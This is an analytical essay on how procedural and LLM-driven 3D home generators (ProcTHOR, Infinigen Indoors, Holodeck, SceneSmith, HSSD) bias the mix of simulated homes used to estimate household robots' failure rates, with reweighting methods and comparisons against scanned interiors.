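Only the rule for placing small objects starts from counts. For each pair of an object type and a receptacle type, such as mugs and countertops, Deitke and colleagues counted how often the object appeared on that receptacle in AI2-iTHOR or RoboTHOR and divided by the number of such receptacles. Artists made both of these earlier sets of scenes by hand, 120 in AI2-iTHOR and 89 in RoboTHOR. The Allen Institute for AI describes the RoboTHOR scenes as "dorm styled". The counts therefore measure how artists arrange objects in a simulated kitchen or student room.

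The program then adds three corrections, called biases, to the counted rate:

chance of trying = source rate + house bias + receptacle bias + object bias

The *house bias* is one random number for the whole house, and it makes some homes tidier than others. It is drawn from −0.3 + 0.4 · Beta(3.5, 1.9), which ranges from −0.3 to +0.1 and averages about −0.04. The *receptacle bias* is +0.4 for shelving units, 0 for chairs and armchairs, and +0.2 for everything else, including countertops. The *object bias* is 0 for most object types.

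An object that was on 30% of the countertops in the source rooms gets +0.20 for the countertop and about −0.04 for the house, so the program tries to place it about 46% of the time. The table gives this probability for a few invented source rates in the tidiest possible house, an average one and the most cluttered one.

| Object and receptacle | Source rate | Tidiest house | Average house | Most cluttered house |
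|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary object on a countertop | 30% | 20% | 46% | 60% |
| Ordinary object on a shelving unit | 30% | 40% | 66% | 80% |
| Ordinary object on a chair | 30% | 0% | 26% | 40% |
| Rare object on a countertop | 2% | 0% | 18% | 32% |
| Spray bottle on a countertop | 2% | 12% | 38% | 52% |

Because the program adds the biases instead of multiplying by them, they have the largest proportional effect on rare objects. An object on 30% of source countertops becomes about one and a half times as common in the average house, and an object on 2% becomes nine times as common. The generated countertops are therefore fuller than the artists' and have a more even mix of objects, while chairs are slightly emptier. Deitke and colleagues set the receptacle biases by hand, according to how good the houses looked.

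A second reason for setting the object biases by hand was to put more target objects, the ones the robot has to find, in each house. Seven types get a positive object bias: house plants (+0.25), basketballs and spray bottles (+0.2), pots, pans and baseball bats (+0.1) and bowls (+0.05). All except pots and pans are on the list of 16 targets. In the search task, a robot succeeds if it reaches any object of the right type, so a house with three plants is easier than a house with one. The bias therefore probably lowers the failure rate when the robot has to find a plant, but it could raise the rate in a task where plants get in the way.

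The program tries five random positions for an object and gives up if none of them fits. If the object fits, the program may add more of the same type to that receptacle, up to three in total. The appendix gives a geometric distribution for the number of extra copies, which usually counts the tries needed before a success. Read that way, the formula gives extra copies more often to objects that were rare in the source rooms, which seems backwards and may be a misprint.

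Because of the limit of three, no generated countertop has eleven dirty mugs. The program also never places a small object such as a fork, pen or mug directly on the floor, although many people would expect a home robot to trip over shoes, toys and charging cables.

### The validator and the homes that never appear

ProcTHOR runs a final check, the *validator*, on the finished house. It puts the robot somewhere inside and finds every position on a 0.25-metre grid that the robot can reach without moving anything. The house passes if each room has at least five reachable positions. If it fails, the program makes a new house from the same room specification.

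Replacing a rejected house with another from the same specification preserves the mix of house sizes, as Deitke and colleagues intended, but it changes the mix in other ways. Within a specification, houses with tight doorways and awkward furniture fail validation more often, and more open ones replace them. The description of the validator doesn't give the share of houses it rejects.

ProcTHOR-10K, the set that Deitke and colleagues released, therefore leaves out several kinds of difficult home. In every house, the robot can reach each room without opening a door or pushing aside an object such as a chair or laundry basket. All the houses have one floor, so there are no stairs to climb or fall down. They also contain no people or pets that could get in the robot's way.

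Leaving out these homes probably makes the estimated failure rate too low. Suppose, in an invented example, that 8% of houses have a blocked room before the validator runs, and that a policy fails 60% of the time in those houses and 10% elsewhere. The failure rate is 0.08 × 60% + 0.92 × 10% = 14% over all the houses, but 10% over those the validator keeps. Leaving out stairs, pets and objects on the floor also lowers the estimate, unless the robot handles them as well as everything else.

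Some of the generator's features can instead make objects harder to find than in real homes. Its houses are spacious, so a search for an apple takes longer, and a robot with a limited number of steps may run out. Real people also put things where they are useful, and a robot can learn those habits. Deitke and colleagues give the example of a toilet, which would be much harder to find if it could be anywhere in the house than if it was always in the bathroom. ProcTHOR puts toilets in bathrooms, but where its rules miss a regularity of real homes, searching a generated house is harder than searching a real one. The estimated failure rate could therefore be too high for finding objects while it is too low for carrying them.

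Whether the validator counts a room as blocked also depends on the robot's size. A house that passes with a small wheeled robot may have a passage too narrow for a humanoid. The validator checks only movement between rooms, not whether an arm can reach the back of a shelf or a drawer can open fully, so a test of those tasks needs a separate check or will include some impossible cases.

### Many houses, few mugs

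Deitke and colleagues estimate that 16 specifications can yield over 100 billion layouts, and that their 18 object groups have about 19 million possible combinations of models. The library has only 1,633 models of 108 types, an average of about 15 per type. A group with a television stand, a television, a sofa and an armchair has 810,000 combinations if there are 30 models for each slot, but a robot that has seen all of them has seen only 120 different objects.

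Test houses draw on even fewer object models. For types with more than five models, about two thirds of the models go into the training houses, a sixth into the validation houses (for tuning) and a sixth into the test houses. Suppose there are 15 mug models, the average for a type, and each house has two mugs. The 10,000 training houses then contain 20,000 mugs but only ten mug models, each appearing about 2,000 times. The 1,000 test houses contain two or three mug models.

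This matters when failures depend on the object. A gripper might be unable to hold 10% of the mugs people own, perhaps because the handles are too small, and never drop the others. If the test houses have three mug models, each drawn independently from the mugs people own, the chance that the gripper can hold all three is 0.9³, or 73%. The measured failure rate is then zero, however many houses the test includes. If the gripper cannot hold one of the three, the measured rate is about 33%. The test never gives a rate close to 10%, and the usual confidence interval would be misleading because it assumes a sample of 1,000 houses when the sample is really three mugs.

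ProcTHOR gives a vase, statue or bottle a random colour 80% of the time, and in training it often swaps materials between similar objects. A policy may learn from this to ignore colour, but the benefit is limited because the objects' shapes, such as a mug's handle, don't change.

For object types with five or fewer models, such as forks, the same models can appear in both training and testing. A policy will probably fail less often with forks it trained with than with unfamiliar ones. Deitke and colleagues planned to expand the library from public collections of 3D objects.

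### Weights over the recorded choices

ProcTHOR's probabilities are known, so a tester with data on real homes could reweight its results to correct some of these faults. Call the program's choices on the way to one house z_1, z_2 and so on, and let g_i be the probability it gives to choice z_i after the earlier ones. (For a continuous choice such as the scaling factor, g_i is a density.) The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the g_i. If r_i is the probability of the same choice in a population of real homes, each test result gets the weight

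weight = (r_1 / g_1) · (r_2 / g_2) · …

Choices that the tester has no reason to correct have a ratio of 1 and drop out. Different sequences of choices can lead to the same house. Adding them all up would be impractical, but it is unnecessary because the average over sequences is already the average over houses.

Suppose a survey found that 60% of homes have a fully open connection between kitchen and living room, compared with 37.5% of ProcTHOR's houses. Results from ProcTHOR houses with this connection would get a weight of 0.6/0.375 = 1.6, and results from the others 0.4/0.625 = 0.64. The weighted failure rate would then be the rate for homes with the surveyed share of open kitchens, as long as those homes otherwise match ProcTHOR's.

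Correcting many choices at once makes the estimate less precise. If ten independent choices each needed weights like these, 10,000 test houses would give about as precise an estimate as 1,400 houses drawn directly from the corrected mix. Many of ProcTHOR's choices also have no obvious counterpart in reality. For example, there is no census data on how often the next piece of furniture goes in the largest rectangle of free floor.

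The weights are valid only if the program still follows the published probabilities. There is little sign that it has changed. Allen Institute for AI's *ProcTHOR*, the README file of the public code, states that this code generated the paper's houses and mentions no new rules. Safety CLI's *Procthor*, an entry in an index of software packages, lists two development releases, the later one from 21 August 2022, about two months after the paper's June 2022 results. Neither page rules out small edits to the code. Anyone who reports a failure rate computed with ProcTHOR should therefore name the version and any changes to the specifications or biases, which are easy to edit. Allen Institute for AI's *Phone2Proc* is a separate program that generates ProcTHOR-style houses from a phone scan of a real space.

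Calculating the weights also requires a record of the generator's choices. Each released house is a file of several thousand lines that describes the finished result. A tester can use it to count the rooms or see whether the kitchen is open. But the house bias is hard to recover, because a tidy kitchen can come from a low bias or from chance. According to the paper's datasheet, the files come without raw data. A tester who wants to reweight by clutter would have to run the generator again and log every draw.

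When the program discards a result and redraws, each surviving result has a higher probability than the product of the g_i. If a specification passes the validator 60% of the time, the probability of each surviving sequence is that product divided by 0.6. This correction would cancel out if every specification passed equally often, but cramped specifications presumably pass less often than open ones. The passing rate also changes when the tester changes the mix.

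Suppose a tester uses importance sampling to find more failures, raising the chance of awkward door positions. This lowers the pass rate from 60% to 30% for small flats and from 90% to 80% for large houses. To recover the original mix, the tester has to multiply the usual weights by an extra 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for flats and 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 for houses. Without this correction, flats would count almost 1.8 times as much, relative to houses, as they should.

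A tester can estimate the passing rates by counting how many tries each specification takes. Alternatively, the tester can log the rejected tries and treat them as part of the sequence. The product of all the ratios, including those for rejected tries, is then the correct weight without any passing rates, though the extra ratios make the estimate noisier. The same logging works for the smaller redraws that happen when doors collide or furniture models in a group overlap.

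Reweighting can't account for homes with stairs, because ProcTHOR never generates them, but it does generate and then discard houses that fail its validator. A tester could keep these houses, run the robot in them and count the task as failed if the robot can't get to the right room. The failure rate would then include blocked rooms, but in proportions set by ProcTHOR's furniture rules, which may not match those in real homes.

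## Infinigen Indoors, layouts written by language models, and HSSD

Many of ProcTHOR's probabilities are guesses, but anyone can look them up and replace them. Infinigen Indoors, Holodeck and SceneSmith don't specify most of the corresponding probabilities. They search for a good home or have a language model describe one, and the frequency of each kind of home is a side effect. HSSD is a fixed list of houses, so its frequencies are easy to see, but the list is short.

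### Objects and rules in Infinigen Indoors

Infinigen Indoors generates its objects with 79 small programs written by Raistrick and colleagues, and uses no library of ready-made objects. Each program produces one kind of object, such as a sofa, an oven or a bookcase. It draws random values for settings like the number of seats or the depth of a chair, so every object can have a new shape. The furniture programs alone have 216 such settings. This avoids testing a robot in thousands of houses that all contain the same few objects, but shapes outside the range the programmers allowed still never appear.

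The user describes the home in a constraint language. A *hard constraint* must hold in every finished home, while a *score term* ranks some arrangements above others. The specification for homes has 11 hard constraints and 25 score terms. The total in an appendix is 105 constraints, which includes some for warehouses and seems to count the parts separately. Under the hard constraints, a dining room has one table and exactly four chairs, a kitchen has at most one island and a bathroom has one mirror. The score terms favour a few bulky pieces of furniture, as many small objects as possible, and clear space in front of doors.

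These rules set limits and preferences but include almost no frequencies. For example, a room may have zero to four storage units against its walls, but no rule specifies how often it should have none. The exact rules are often too restrictive, and no household in these homes has two or six dining chairs.

### The floor-plan stage

The program makes houses with one to three floors, so some have stairs, which ProcTHOR's houses never do. For each floor it grows a tree of connected rooms, starting from a living room and adding other rooms at random. On the ground floor, a living room gets a dining room with probability 0.8, and a garage and a bathroom with probability 0.4 each. A dining room always gets a kitchen, and no other room can get one.

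According to the published probabilities, about 18% of ground floors have no kitchen, before the program rejects any plans. A fifth of living rooms have no dining room, but sometimes a second living room has one. A tester who needs kitchens would skip the houses without them and be left only with homes that also have a dining room. The program never generates a small flat with a kitchen off the living room. It also never generates a studio flat, because every living room gets at least one bedroom.

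The program rejects floor plans in which someone would have to walk through another person's bedroom to reach a bathroom, and plans in which a bedroom has no outside wall. Both rules are sensible, but some real homes have layouts that they exclude.

Infinigen Indoors takes its room sizes from a list of typical areas, which Raistrick and colleagues base on "a typical US household" without citing a survey. The list gives 25 for a living room, 20 each for a kitchen, dining room and bedroom, and 7 for a bathroom, presumably in square metres. A one-bedroom home with these rooms would cover 92 square metres, close to the generous size of ProcTHOR's four-room houses.

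To draw the plan, the program adds up the typical areas, makes a random outline of about that size and cuts it into blocks, which it merges and assigns to rooms. It then improves the plan by repeatedly moving a piece of wall by one grid step of 0.5 or swapping two neighbouring rooms. Twelve terms score each version, rewarding square rooms and direct routes from the entrance and penalising narrow passages. The search therefore removes narrow passages where it can, and these are where a robot is most likely to get stuck.

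### Furnishing by simulated annealing

The program uses the same kind of search, *simulated annealing*, to furnish each room, starting from an empty one. At each step it proposes a random change, such as adding or deleting an object, regenerating one with new dimensions, shifting or turning it, or moving it to another wall. The program undoes any change that causes a collision or breaks a required relation, for example by leaving a painting hanging over the edge of its wall.

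Otherwise it calculates the *loss* l, which falls as the arrangement scores better, and accepts the change from arrangement s to arrangement s′ with probability

p = min(1, exp((l(s) − l(s′)) / τ))

The search always accepts a change that lowers the loss. It is more likely to accept one that raises the loss when the *temperature* τ is high, and τ falls exponentially from 0.25 to 0.001 during the search. A change that raises the loss by 0.1 has a 67% chance of being accepted at the start, about 0.2% halfway through and practically none at the end. Accepting worse layouts early lets the program move a sofa out of a mediocre position even if the first step makes the room worse. The program often adds and replaces objects early on, and mostly makes small shifts later.

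In each room the program places the large objects first, then the medium ones, then the small ones. This keeps the search manageable, since a cup's placement depends on the table and the table's on the floor, but it also means the program never chooses a table to suit what will stand on it. Raistrick and colleagues call the procedure "not optimal in any sense" but consider it good enough for attractive scenes. Because the program furnishes each room separately, it has no equivalent of ProcTHOR's house bias, which makes all the rooms of a home tidier or messier together.

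### Good arrangements without a distribution

Statisticians use the same acceptance rule to draw random samples. At a fixed temperature, with suitably balanced moves and enough steps, the search would visit each arrangement with probability proportional to exp(−l(s)/τ). Infinigen lowers the temperature during the search and stops after a set number of steps, so its results don't follow that distribution.

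Sampling exactly from the distribution defined by the loss wouldn't help much anyway. At a temperature of 0.001, an arrangement whose loss is lower by only 0.01 would be about 22,000 times as common, so nearly all the homes would be close to the best-scoring one. The score measures how desirable an arrangement is, and many real homes have undesirable ones. For example, plenty of people keep a bicycle behind a door even though most would agree that it should open freely.

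The score also affects which furniture the program uses. It rewards volume, and the program can swap a piece for a new version of another size, so large sofas are more common in the finished rooms than in the sofa program's output. The random settings of the 79 object programs therefore don't give the frequencies in the finished rooms either.

The amount of clutter depends on how long the search runs. In a test on 20 scenes with 5,000 steps each, the average scene had 29 objects and took 38 minutes. When Raistrick and colleagues let the search run for about 100 minutes, the average rose to 50 objects. Turning off a speed feature that skips small movements unlikely to improve the score also raised the average, from 29 to 45. Twenty scenes is a small sample, but two testers with identical rules could end up with very different amounts of clutter because of a software setting that neither considered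 an assumption about homes.

The setting is also slow. Shang and colleagues say a single living room takes up to ten minutes. At 38 minutes per scene, 10,000 scenes would take one machine 264 days, compared with an hour for ProcTHOR's 10,000 houses. Shortening the search would save time but produce emptier rooms.

Importance weights require the probability of each home under the generator. The probability of one run of the search is the product of the chances at every step. In ProcTHOR such a product was useful because some of the choices, such as an open kitchen, have a counterpart in real homes. A step of the search, such as moving a sofa four centimetres to the left, has no such counterpart, so no survey could measure how often it should happen. The tester would need the probability of the finished room, summed over every run that could end in it, and there are far too many runs to add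 up.

The tree of rooms is an exception, because its random choices have stated probabilities. A tester could log the choices and reweight the results by, say, the number of bedrooms, after correcting for rejected plans. The probabilities of the later stages cancel out of the weight because those stages work the same way whatever the mix of floor plans. The tester would first need to check the published probabilities against the code, because some don't add up to 1. Those for one to four bedrooms on the ground floor are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 1, which add up to 1.9, and those for upper floors add up to 1.1. Changing the last value to 0.1 would make each set add up to 1.

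Users can also set frequencies through the constraints. Someone with data on the number of dining chairs in homes could draw a number from it for each house and make that a hard constraint, replacing the fixed four. Raistrick and colleagues designed the system to let users change and randomise the rules this way. Their experiments used the scenes to train image models to remove shadows and find the edges of objects, tasks that don't require the right mix of homes.

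### Layouts from a prompt

In Holodeck, GPT-4 plans the home and a solver positions objects from a library of about 50,000 models. The solver can keep a bed from overlapping a wall, but whether the floor plan makes sense depends on GPT-4. Pfaff and colleagues, who compared Holodeck with their own system, SceneSmith, found that it had produced a second bedroom that people could reach only through the first bedroom's bathroom, and a hotel that they could enter only through a guest room.

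SceneSmith builds a home in stages, each with its own designer, critic and orchestrator. The first stage lays out the rooms. The next ones add furniture, wall objects and ceiling lights to each room separately, following a prompt for that room. A model then selects the furniture that will hold small objects and writes a prompt for each piece that suggests items and a style, such as "minimalist" or "cluttered". The critic scores each proposal from 0 to 10 on qualities such as realism and layout, and the orchestrator can return to an earlier version if the scores drop.

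SceneSmith generates most of its objects by having an image model draw each one from a description and another model turn the picture into a 3D shape. Cabinets and other objects with moving parts come from an existing library. A physics simulation then lets everything settle, and the program removes whatever has fallen over or off its surface. SceneSmith can also make deliberate piles, such as dirty dishes in the sink or toys on the floor, which ProcTHOR cannot do.

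Neither system starts from a distribution of homes, but using one implies a distribution. If a tester uses prompt t with frequency P(t), and the system turns it into home h with probability M(h | t), the generator's mix is

G(h) = Σ P(t) · M(h | t)

where the sum runs over the prompts. The tester controls P(t) but doesn't know M. One prompt in SceneSmith's test set asks for "A bedroom with a bed and a wardrobe." Everything else in the room, from the lamp to the number of books, reflects what the models associate with bedrooms. They learned that from text and pictures, and people photograph and describe their bedrooms selectively, usually after making the bed.

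Even small changes in wording can shift M. Pfaff and colleagues noticed that the agents liked round numbers, placing furniture exactly 1.0 metre from a wall or turning it by exactly 90 degrees. They now add random noise to every position, and the amount depends on keywords in the prompt. The typical displacement is 3 centimetres if the prompt has words like "cozy" or "lived-in" or no keyword at all, and 1 millimetre if it has "showroom" or "pristine". Pfaff and colleagues could correct this habit because round numbers are easy to spot. Detecting that the models put a fruit bowl on too many tables would require a count of fruit bowls in real homes.

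M also depends on the rest of the system. Given the same 179 prompts for single rooms, SceneSmith placed an average of 71 objects per room, Holodeck 23 and LayoutVLM 11. SceneSmith placed 54 without its critic, and LayoutVLM placed 14 with a larger object library. These comparisons change more than the language model, so they don't show what a new version of GPT alone would do, but they do show that a prompt by itself determines very little about a scene. A tester who reports a failure rate from such scenes should name every model involved and publish the scenes, since the company behind a language model can change or withdraw it.

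The density needed for importance weights cannot practically be computed here either. A language model assigns a probability to each word it writes, but many different conversations between the agents can lead to the same room, and the image model and the physics simulation add more randomness.

### SceneSmith's policy test

Pfaff and colleagues also used SceneSmith to test a robot policy without writing any scenes or success rules by hand. They chose four tasks, and a language model wrote scene prompts for each, varying details such as the room's style (modern or rustic) and the fruit in it (apples or bananas). SceneSmith then generated 25 scenes per task. The language model therefore determined the mix of homes both when it wrote the prompts and when it filled in the rooms.

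The robot was a simulated arm on a wheeled base. Its policy used conventional motion planning, with a vision-language model to identify which object to pick up. The simulator gave the policy the outline of each object. The researchers also made a worse version of the policy by removing the limits on the gripper's speed and the extra clearance it kept while carrying something. They ran both versions in the same 100 scenes.

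| Task | Standard policy | Degraded policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit from bowl to plate | 3 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Coke can from shelf to table | 6 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Cup from floor to sink | 4 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Water bottle from kitchen to living room | 3 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| All tasks | 16% | 12% |

An AI agent judged success from object positions and rendered images. Pfaff and colleagues checked all 300 judgments, which covered each scene before the test and after each policy's attempt, and agreed with 299 (99.7%). The one disagreement was about a fruit that landed on the edge of a plate. This agreement rate is less impressive than it looks because nearly all the judgments were failures. The prompts ensured that no task was already done at the start, and the two policies had about 28 successes between them, so a judge that always answered "failed" would have agreed with people about 90% of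 the time. Still, missing one success in almost thirty is good enough for a test of this size.

Pfaff and colleagues conclude that the system "can detect meaningful differences in policy quality". The numbers don't support this. If we treat the two sets of runs as unpaired, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.16 × 0.84/100 + 0.12 × 0.88/100) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points, which is more than the difference of 4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +14 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points, they would have needed about 1,200 scenes per policy.

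The runs were paired, however, since both policies faced the same scenes, and paired data can be more informative. Only the scenes where one policy succeeded and the other failed help show which is better, and the published totals don't give their number. At one extreme, the degraded policy succeeded only where the standard one did, which would leave four such scenes, all in favour of the standard policy. If the policies were equally good, the chance of all four favouring the same policy would be 1 in 8. At the other extreme, the two policies never succeeded in the same scene, so the split would be 16 to 12, and a gap at least that wide would arise by chance more than half the time.

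So even with the most favourable pairing, the result would not reach the usual 5% significance threshold. Scene-by-scene results would still be worth publishing, because they would show whether both policies failed in the same rooms. The direction of the difference is believable because the researchers deliberately made the second policy worse, but the test alone does not establish it.

The 16% itself has a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 24%.

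### HSSD as a finite collection

Khanna and colleagues licensed HSSD's houses from Floorplanner, a design website where estate agents had drawn most of them. They separated the designs into 18,656 object models in 466 categories. Many of the models copy furniture and appliances of particular brands. Some models combined several things, such as a dining table with its plates and cutlery. Four graduate students split 1,662 of these into more than 11,000 parts, so that a simulated robot could pick up a plate without lifting the table. For tests in which a robot only has to find objects, the team also removed people, animals and the doors between rooms.

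A failure rate in HSSD is an average over 211 houses,

p = (1/211) · Σ s(h_i)

so each house counts for about 0.47%. The probabilities are completely known, at 1/211 for every house in the set and zero for every other home on Earth. A tester can run the robot in all of the houses and has no sampling error from the choice of houses, provided the claim is about these 211.

The number of houses in a dataset limits how precisely we can estimate a robot's failure rate in other homes, however many attempts the robot makes in each house. Suppose a policy always fails in 5% of homes and never fails in the rest. Even if HSSD's 211 houses were a random sample of housing, the estimated failure rate would have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, and more attempts in the same houses wouldn't reduce it. The sample would also have a 12% chance of containing no homes of a kind that makes up 1% of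 the housing stock.

The people who drew HSSD's houses also had reasons to draw some homes and skip others. Estate agents draw plans of homes that are for sale or to let, and probably do so more often when the commission covers the work. Public housing, rooms in shared houses and homes that have stayed in one family for decades are therefore likely to be rare in HSSD. Agents trying to sell a house also have little reason to draw the laundry on the bed or the pile of shoes by the door, and they may furnish an empty house with pieces that were never in it.

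Reweighting could correct the mix of house types, but in such a small set it could give a few houses too much influence. If only ten of the houses were small flats and 40% of real homes were, each of the ten would carry 4% of the total weight. A robot that got stuck behind a badly placed armchair in one of those flats would add four percentage points to its failure rate. Researchers can instead add clutter or move the furniture, since the objects are separate. The altered house would keep the agent's walls, but the researchers would have chosen its clutter.

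### The generators compared

In the table, a density is a probability that a tester could put in the denominator of an importance weight.

| Generator | Source of the frequencies | Does a density exist? | Examples of what it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcTHOR | Hand-set probabilities, and object counts from rooms that artists made | Yes, for the sequence of recorded choices | Stairs, blocked rooms, small objects on the floor |
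| Infinigen Indoors | Hand-set room probabilities, typical US room sizes, score weights and length of the search | Only for the tree of rooms | Studio flats, kitchens without a dining room, dining tables with two or six chairs |
| Holodeck | The user's prompts, GPT-4 and the position solver | No | Objects outside its library, homes that nobody prompts for |
| SceneSmith | The user's prompts, several AI models and the critic's scores | No | Objects that fall during the physics check, homes that nobody prompts for |
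| HSSD | Choices of Floorplanner's users, mostly estate agents | Yes, 1/211 for each house and zero elsewhere | Every home outside the 211 |

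## Comparing generated homes with scanned homes and with human ratings

A generator's rules don't show how far its frequencies are from those of real homes. Researchers have compared generated homes with scans of real interiors and asked people to rate them. Khanna and colleagues compared ProcTHOR and HSSD with three collections of scans: HM3DSem (the labelled part of HM3D), Matterport3D (MP3D) and Gibson. They concluded that HSSD is closer to real interiors in its dimensions, its images and the objects it contains. Their measurements support this for images, object counts and which objects stand near each other, but ProcTHOR is closer to HM3DSem in average floor area and on their measure of clutter.

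### Area, clutter and object counts

*Navigable area* is the floor area that a robot's base can occupy without touching anything, so it is smaller than the home's total floor area. *Navigation complexity* is the highest ratio of route length to straight-line distance between any two points in the home. A value of 10 could mean that two points one metre apart, on either side of a wall, are connected by a ten-metre route.

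*Multimodal Perception for Goal-oriented Navigation* (2025), a survey, defines Khanna and colleagues' *clutter* as the surface area of everything near the navigable floor, divided by the navigable area. This includes walls and wardrobes, which people wouldn't normally call clutter, as well as toys. *Object instances* are the labelled objects in a scene, excluding walls, floors and ceilings.

| Average per scene | ProcTHOR | HSSD | HM3DSem | MP3D | Gibson (35 scenes) |
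|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigable area (m²) | 67.4 | 252.2 | 114.4 | 328.4 | 139.4 |
| Navigation complexity | 10.0 | 13.7 | 9.7 | 12.8 | 8.8 |
| Clutter | 5.2 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Object categories | 40.5 | 61.5 | 103.9 | 95.5 | 15.5 |
| Object instances | 74.7 | 329.7 | 327.5 | 565.0 | 68.5 |

ProcTHOR's average navigable area is 47 m² below HM3DSem's, and HSSD's is 138 m² above it. Khanna and colleagues base their claim about size on a plot of the whole distribution, where ProcTHOR's areas form a narrow peak at small values and HSSD's spread out more like those of the scans. The averages and the plot can both be right, because a generator can come close to the right average and still make too few large homes.

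The spread matters for tests in which a robot has to find something. Khanna and colleagues found many short trips in ProcTHOR, mostly in houses with one to three rooms, while trip lengths in HSSD and HM3DSem were similar to each other. A policy that gets lost on long trips would therefore seem more reliable in ProcTHOR than in the scans. But HSSD's scenes also include gardens and balconies, and if the 252.2 m² figure includes these areas, the houses themselves are smaller.

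The choice of scans also affects the result. The average navigable area of all 306 scanned scenes in the table is about 180 m², closer to HSSD's average than to ProcTHOR's. But HM3DSem is the better reference for homes, because MP3D includes public and commercial buildings.

ProcTHOR's clutter score is closer to those of all three sets of scans, but the score is a poor guide to how hard a home is for a robot. A narrow, empty corridor scores high because it has a lot of wall for each square metre of floor. A few toys in the middle of a large living room add little surface, so they barely raise the score. Digital furniture may also score higher than scanned furniture because it has backs and undersides that scanners don't capture. That could help explain why every synthetic set Khanna and colleagues measured, including three not in the table, scored higher than every set of scans.

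The clutter score also depends on how researchers compute it and which scenes they include. For RoboTHOR, one of the artist-made sets that ProcTHOR's object counts are based on, Khanna and colleagues report 5.8, while the survey repeats an earlier figure of 8.2. This 2.4-point gap is more than three times the gap between the scores for ProcTHOR and HSSD.

Of the measures in the table, HSSD matches HM3DSem most closely on number of objects, with 329.7 per scene against 327.5. But HSSD's houses have more than twice the navigable area. Dividing the average number of objects by the average area gives about 1.1 objects per square metre in ProcTHOR, 1.3 in HSSD and 2.9 in HM3DSem. A robot crossing a room in HSSD would therefore pass fewer than half as many objects per square metre as in HM3DSem, and only slightly more than in ProcTHOR.

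Object counts also depend on how finely people label things. HM3DSem has 1,533 categories, compared with 466 in HSSD and 95 in ProcTHOR. If one annotator labels only a bed and another labels the bed, two pillows and a blanket, the second counts four times as many objects. The Gibson subset has only 35 categories, which probably explains why its average of 68.5 objects is so low. Compared with that subset alone, ProcTHOR would have almost exactly the right number of objects.

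### Images and neighbouring objects

The *Fréchet inception distance* (FID) measures how different two sets of images are. A neural network trained to recognise objects turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. For each set, the researcher calculates the average features μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how the features vary together. The distance is then

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

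where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. An FID of zero means that the averages and covariances are the same, although the sets can still differ in other ways. Khanna and colleagues rendered images of ProcTHOR and HSSD and compared them with images of the scans. They also compared the scans with each other.

| Images from | FID to HM3D | FID to Gibson | FID to MP3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcTHOR | 88.5 | 95.6 | 87.2 |
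| HSSD | 65.2 | 73.0 | 61.6 |
| HM3D | – | 18.4 | 25.2 |
| Gibson | 18.4 | – | 38.4 |
| MP3D | 25.3 | 38.5 | – |

HSSD is closer than ProcTHOR to all three sets of scans. It is still about three and a half times as far from HM3D as Gibson is, and it closes less than a third of the gap between ProcTHOR and Gibson.

The FID doesn't measure how much of the remaining distance matters for a base distribution. Khanna and colleagues point out that it depends on the renderer as well as the scenes, and they used a simple, fast renderer. Better lighting could lower the FID even if the scenes stayed the same. The score therefore mixes the fidelity gap with the distribution gap, and it could improve even if the mix of homes got worse.

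The comparison of neighbouring objects depends less on rendering. It uses 28 categories that appear in all the sets, such as beds, bowls, shoes and toasters, and counts how often the centres of two objects are less than a metre apart. *Spearman's rank correlation* then measures how closely two sets agree on the order of the category pairs, from most to least frequent. It is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

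The correlation with HM3DSem was 0.083 for ProcTHOR and 0.219 for HSSD. With MP3D it was 0.017 for ProcTHOR and 0.103 for HSSD. HSSD is closer to both sets of scans, but none of the correlations is high. Twenty-eight categories make 378 pairs, so two unrelated orderings of the pairs would typically have a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative, by chance. By that rough standard, ProcTHOR's ordering is hard to distinguish from an unrelated one. Real interiors differ too, so how much better HSSD could do depends on how strongly two sets of scans correlate.

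Khanna and colleagues also grouped the categories that tend to occur together and compared the groups between sets using the *Jaccard index*, the number of categories two groups share divided by the number found in at least one of them. The average was 0.40 between HSSD and HM3DSem and 0.14 between ProcTHOR and HM3DSem. Against MP3D, HSSD averaged 0.28 and ProcTHOR averaged 0.07.

These results are the paper's best evidence that HSSD's rooms are arranged more like real ones. But the list of categories leaves out many objects that matter to a household robot. It includes shoes but no toys, laundry, bags or charging cables, so a generator could match every pair on the list and still produce floors much clearer than those of real homes.

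### Scans as a yardstick

The scan datasets differ so much from each other that "closer to the scans" is a weak claim. MP3D's average scene has almost three times the navigable area of HM3DSem's, and its clutter score is 30% lower. *MINOS* (2017) reports that MP3D's buildings average 24.5 rooms and 560 m² of floor, so a generator that matched those numbers would be a poor model of ordinary flats.

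None of the collections is a random sample of homes. Someone has to visit each home with a camera, and the owner has to agree. Owners probably tidy up first, and homes that would embarrass their owners are likely to be missing. The collections are also small. Even a random sample of 181 homes, the size of HM3DSem here, would have a 16% chance of missing a kind of home that makes up 1% of housing.

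Scanning also introduces errors. Khanna and colleagues mention that scans often lack thin structures and shiny surfaces, so a chair may have no legs, and that some walls have holes. According to *Multimodal Perception for Goal-oriented Navigation*, 560 of HM3D's scenes had such defects in fewer than 5% of views, compared with only 175 of Gibson's. The other 440 HM3D scenes had them in at least 5% of views. A difference between generated and scanned homes can therefore come from scanning errors.

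The scans are still useful for finding large errors. If all three sets had far more objects per room than a generator's homes, the generator would probably be wrong, even though each set has its own faults. But the scans can't show whether 20% or 30% of homes have a cluttered kitchen, and failure rates depend on numbers like that.

### Two tests for whole distributions

Comparing averages one at a time can miss other differences between two distributions. *Two-sample tests* are general statistical methods for deciding whether two sets of examples come from the same distribution, and two of them suit generated homes.

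The first is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). The researcher chooses a function k that gives a high value to similar homes and a low value to different ones. If x and x′ are two scanned homes and y and y′ are two generated ones, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)]

where E is the average over all such pairs. The result is positive if homes resemble others from their own set more than they resemble homes from the other set. To find out whether a positive result could be chance, the researcher shuffles the labels "scanned" and "generated" many times and recalculates it. If the original value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the two sets probably differ.

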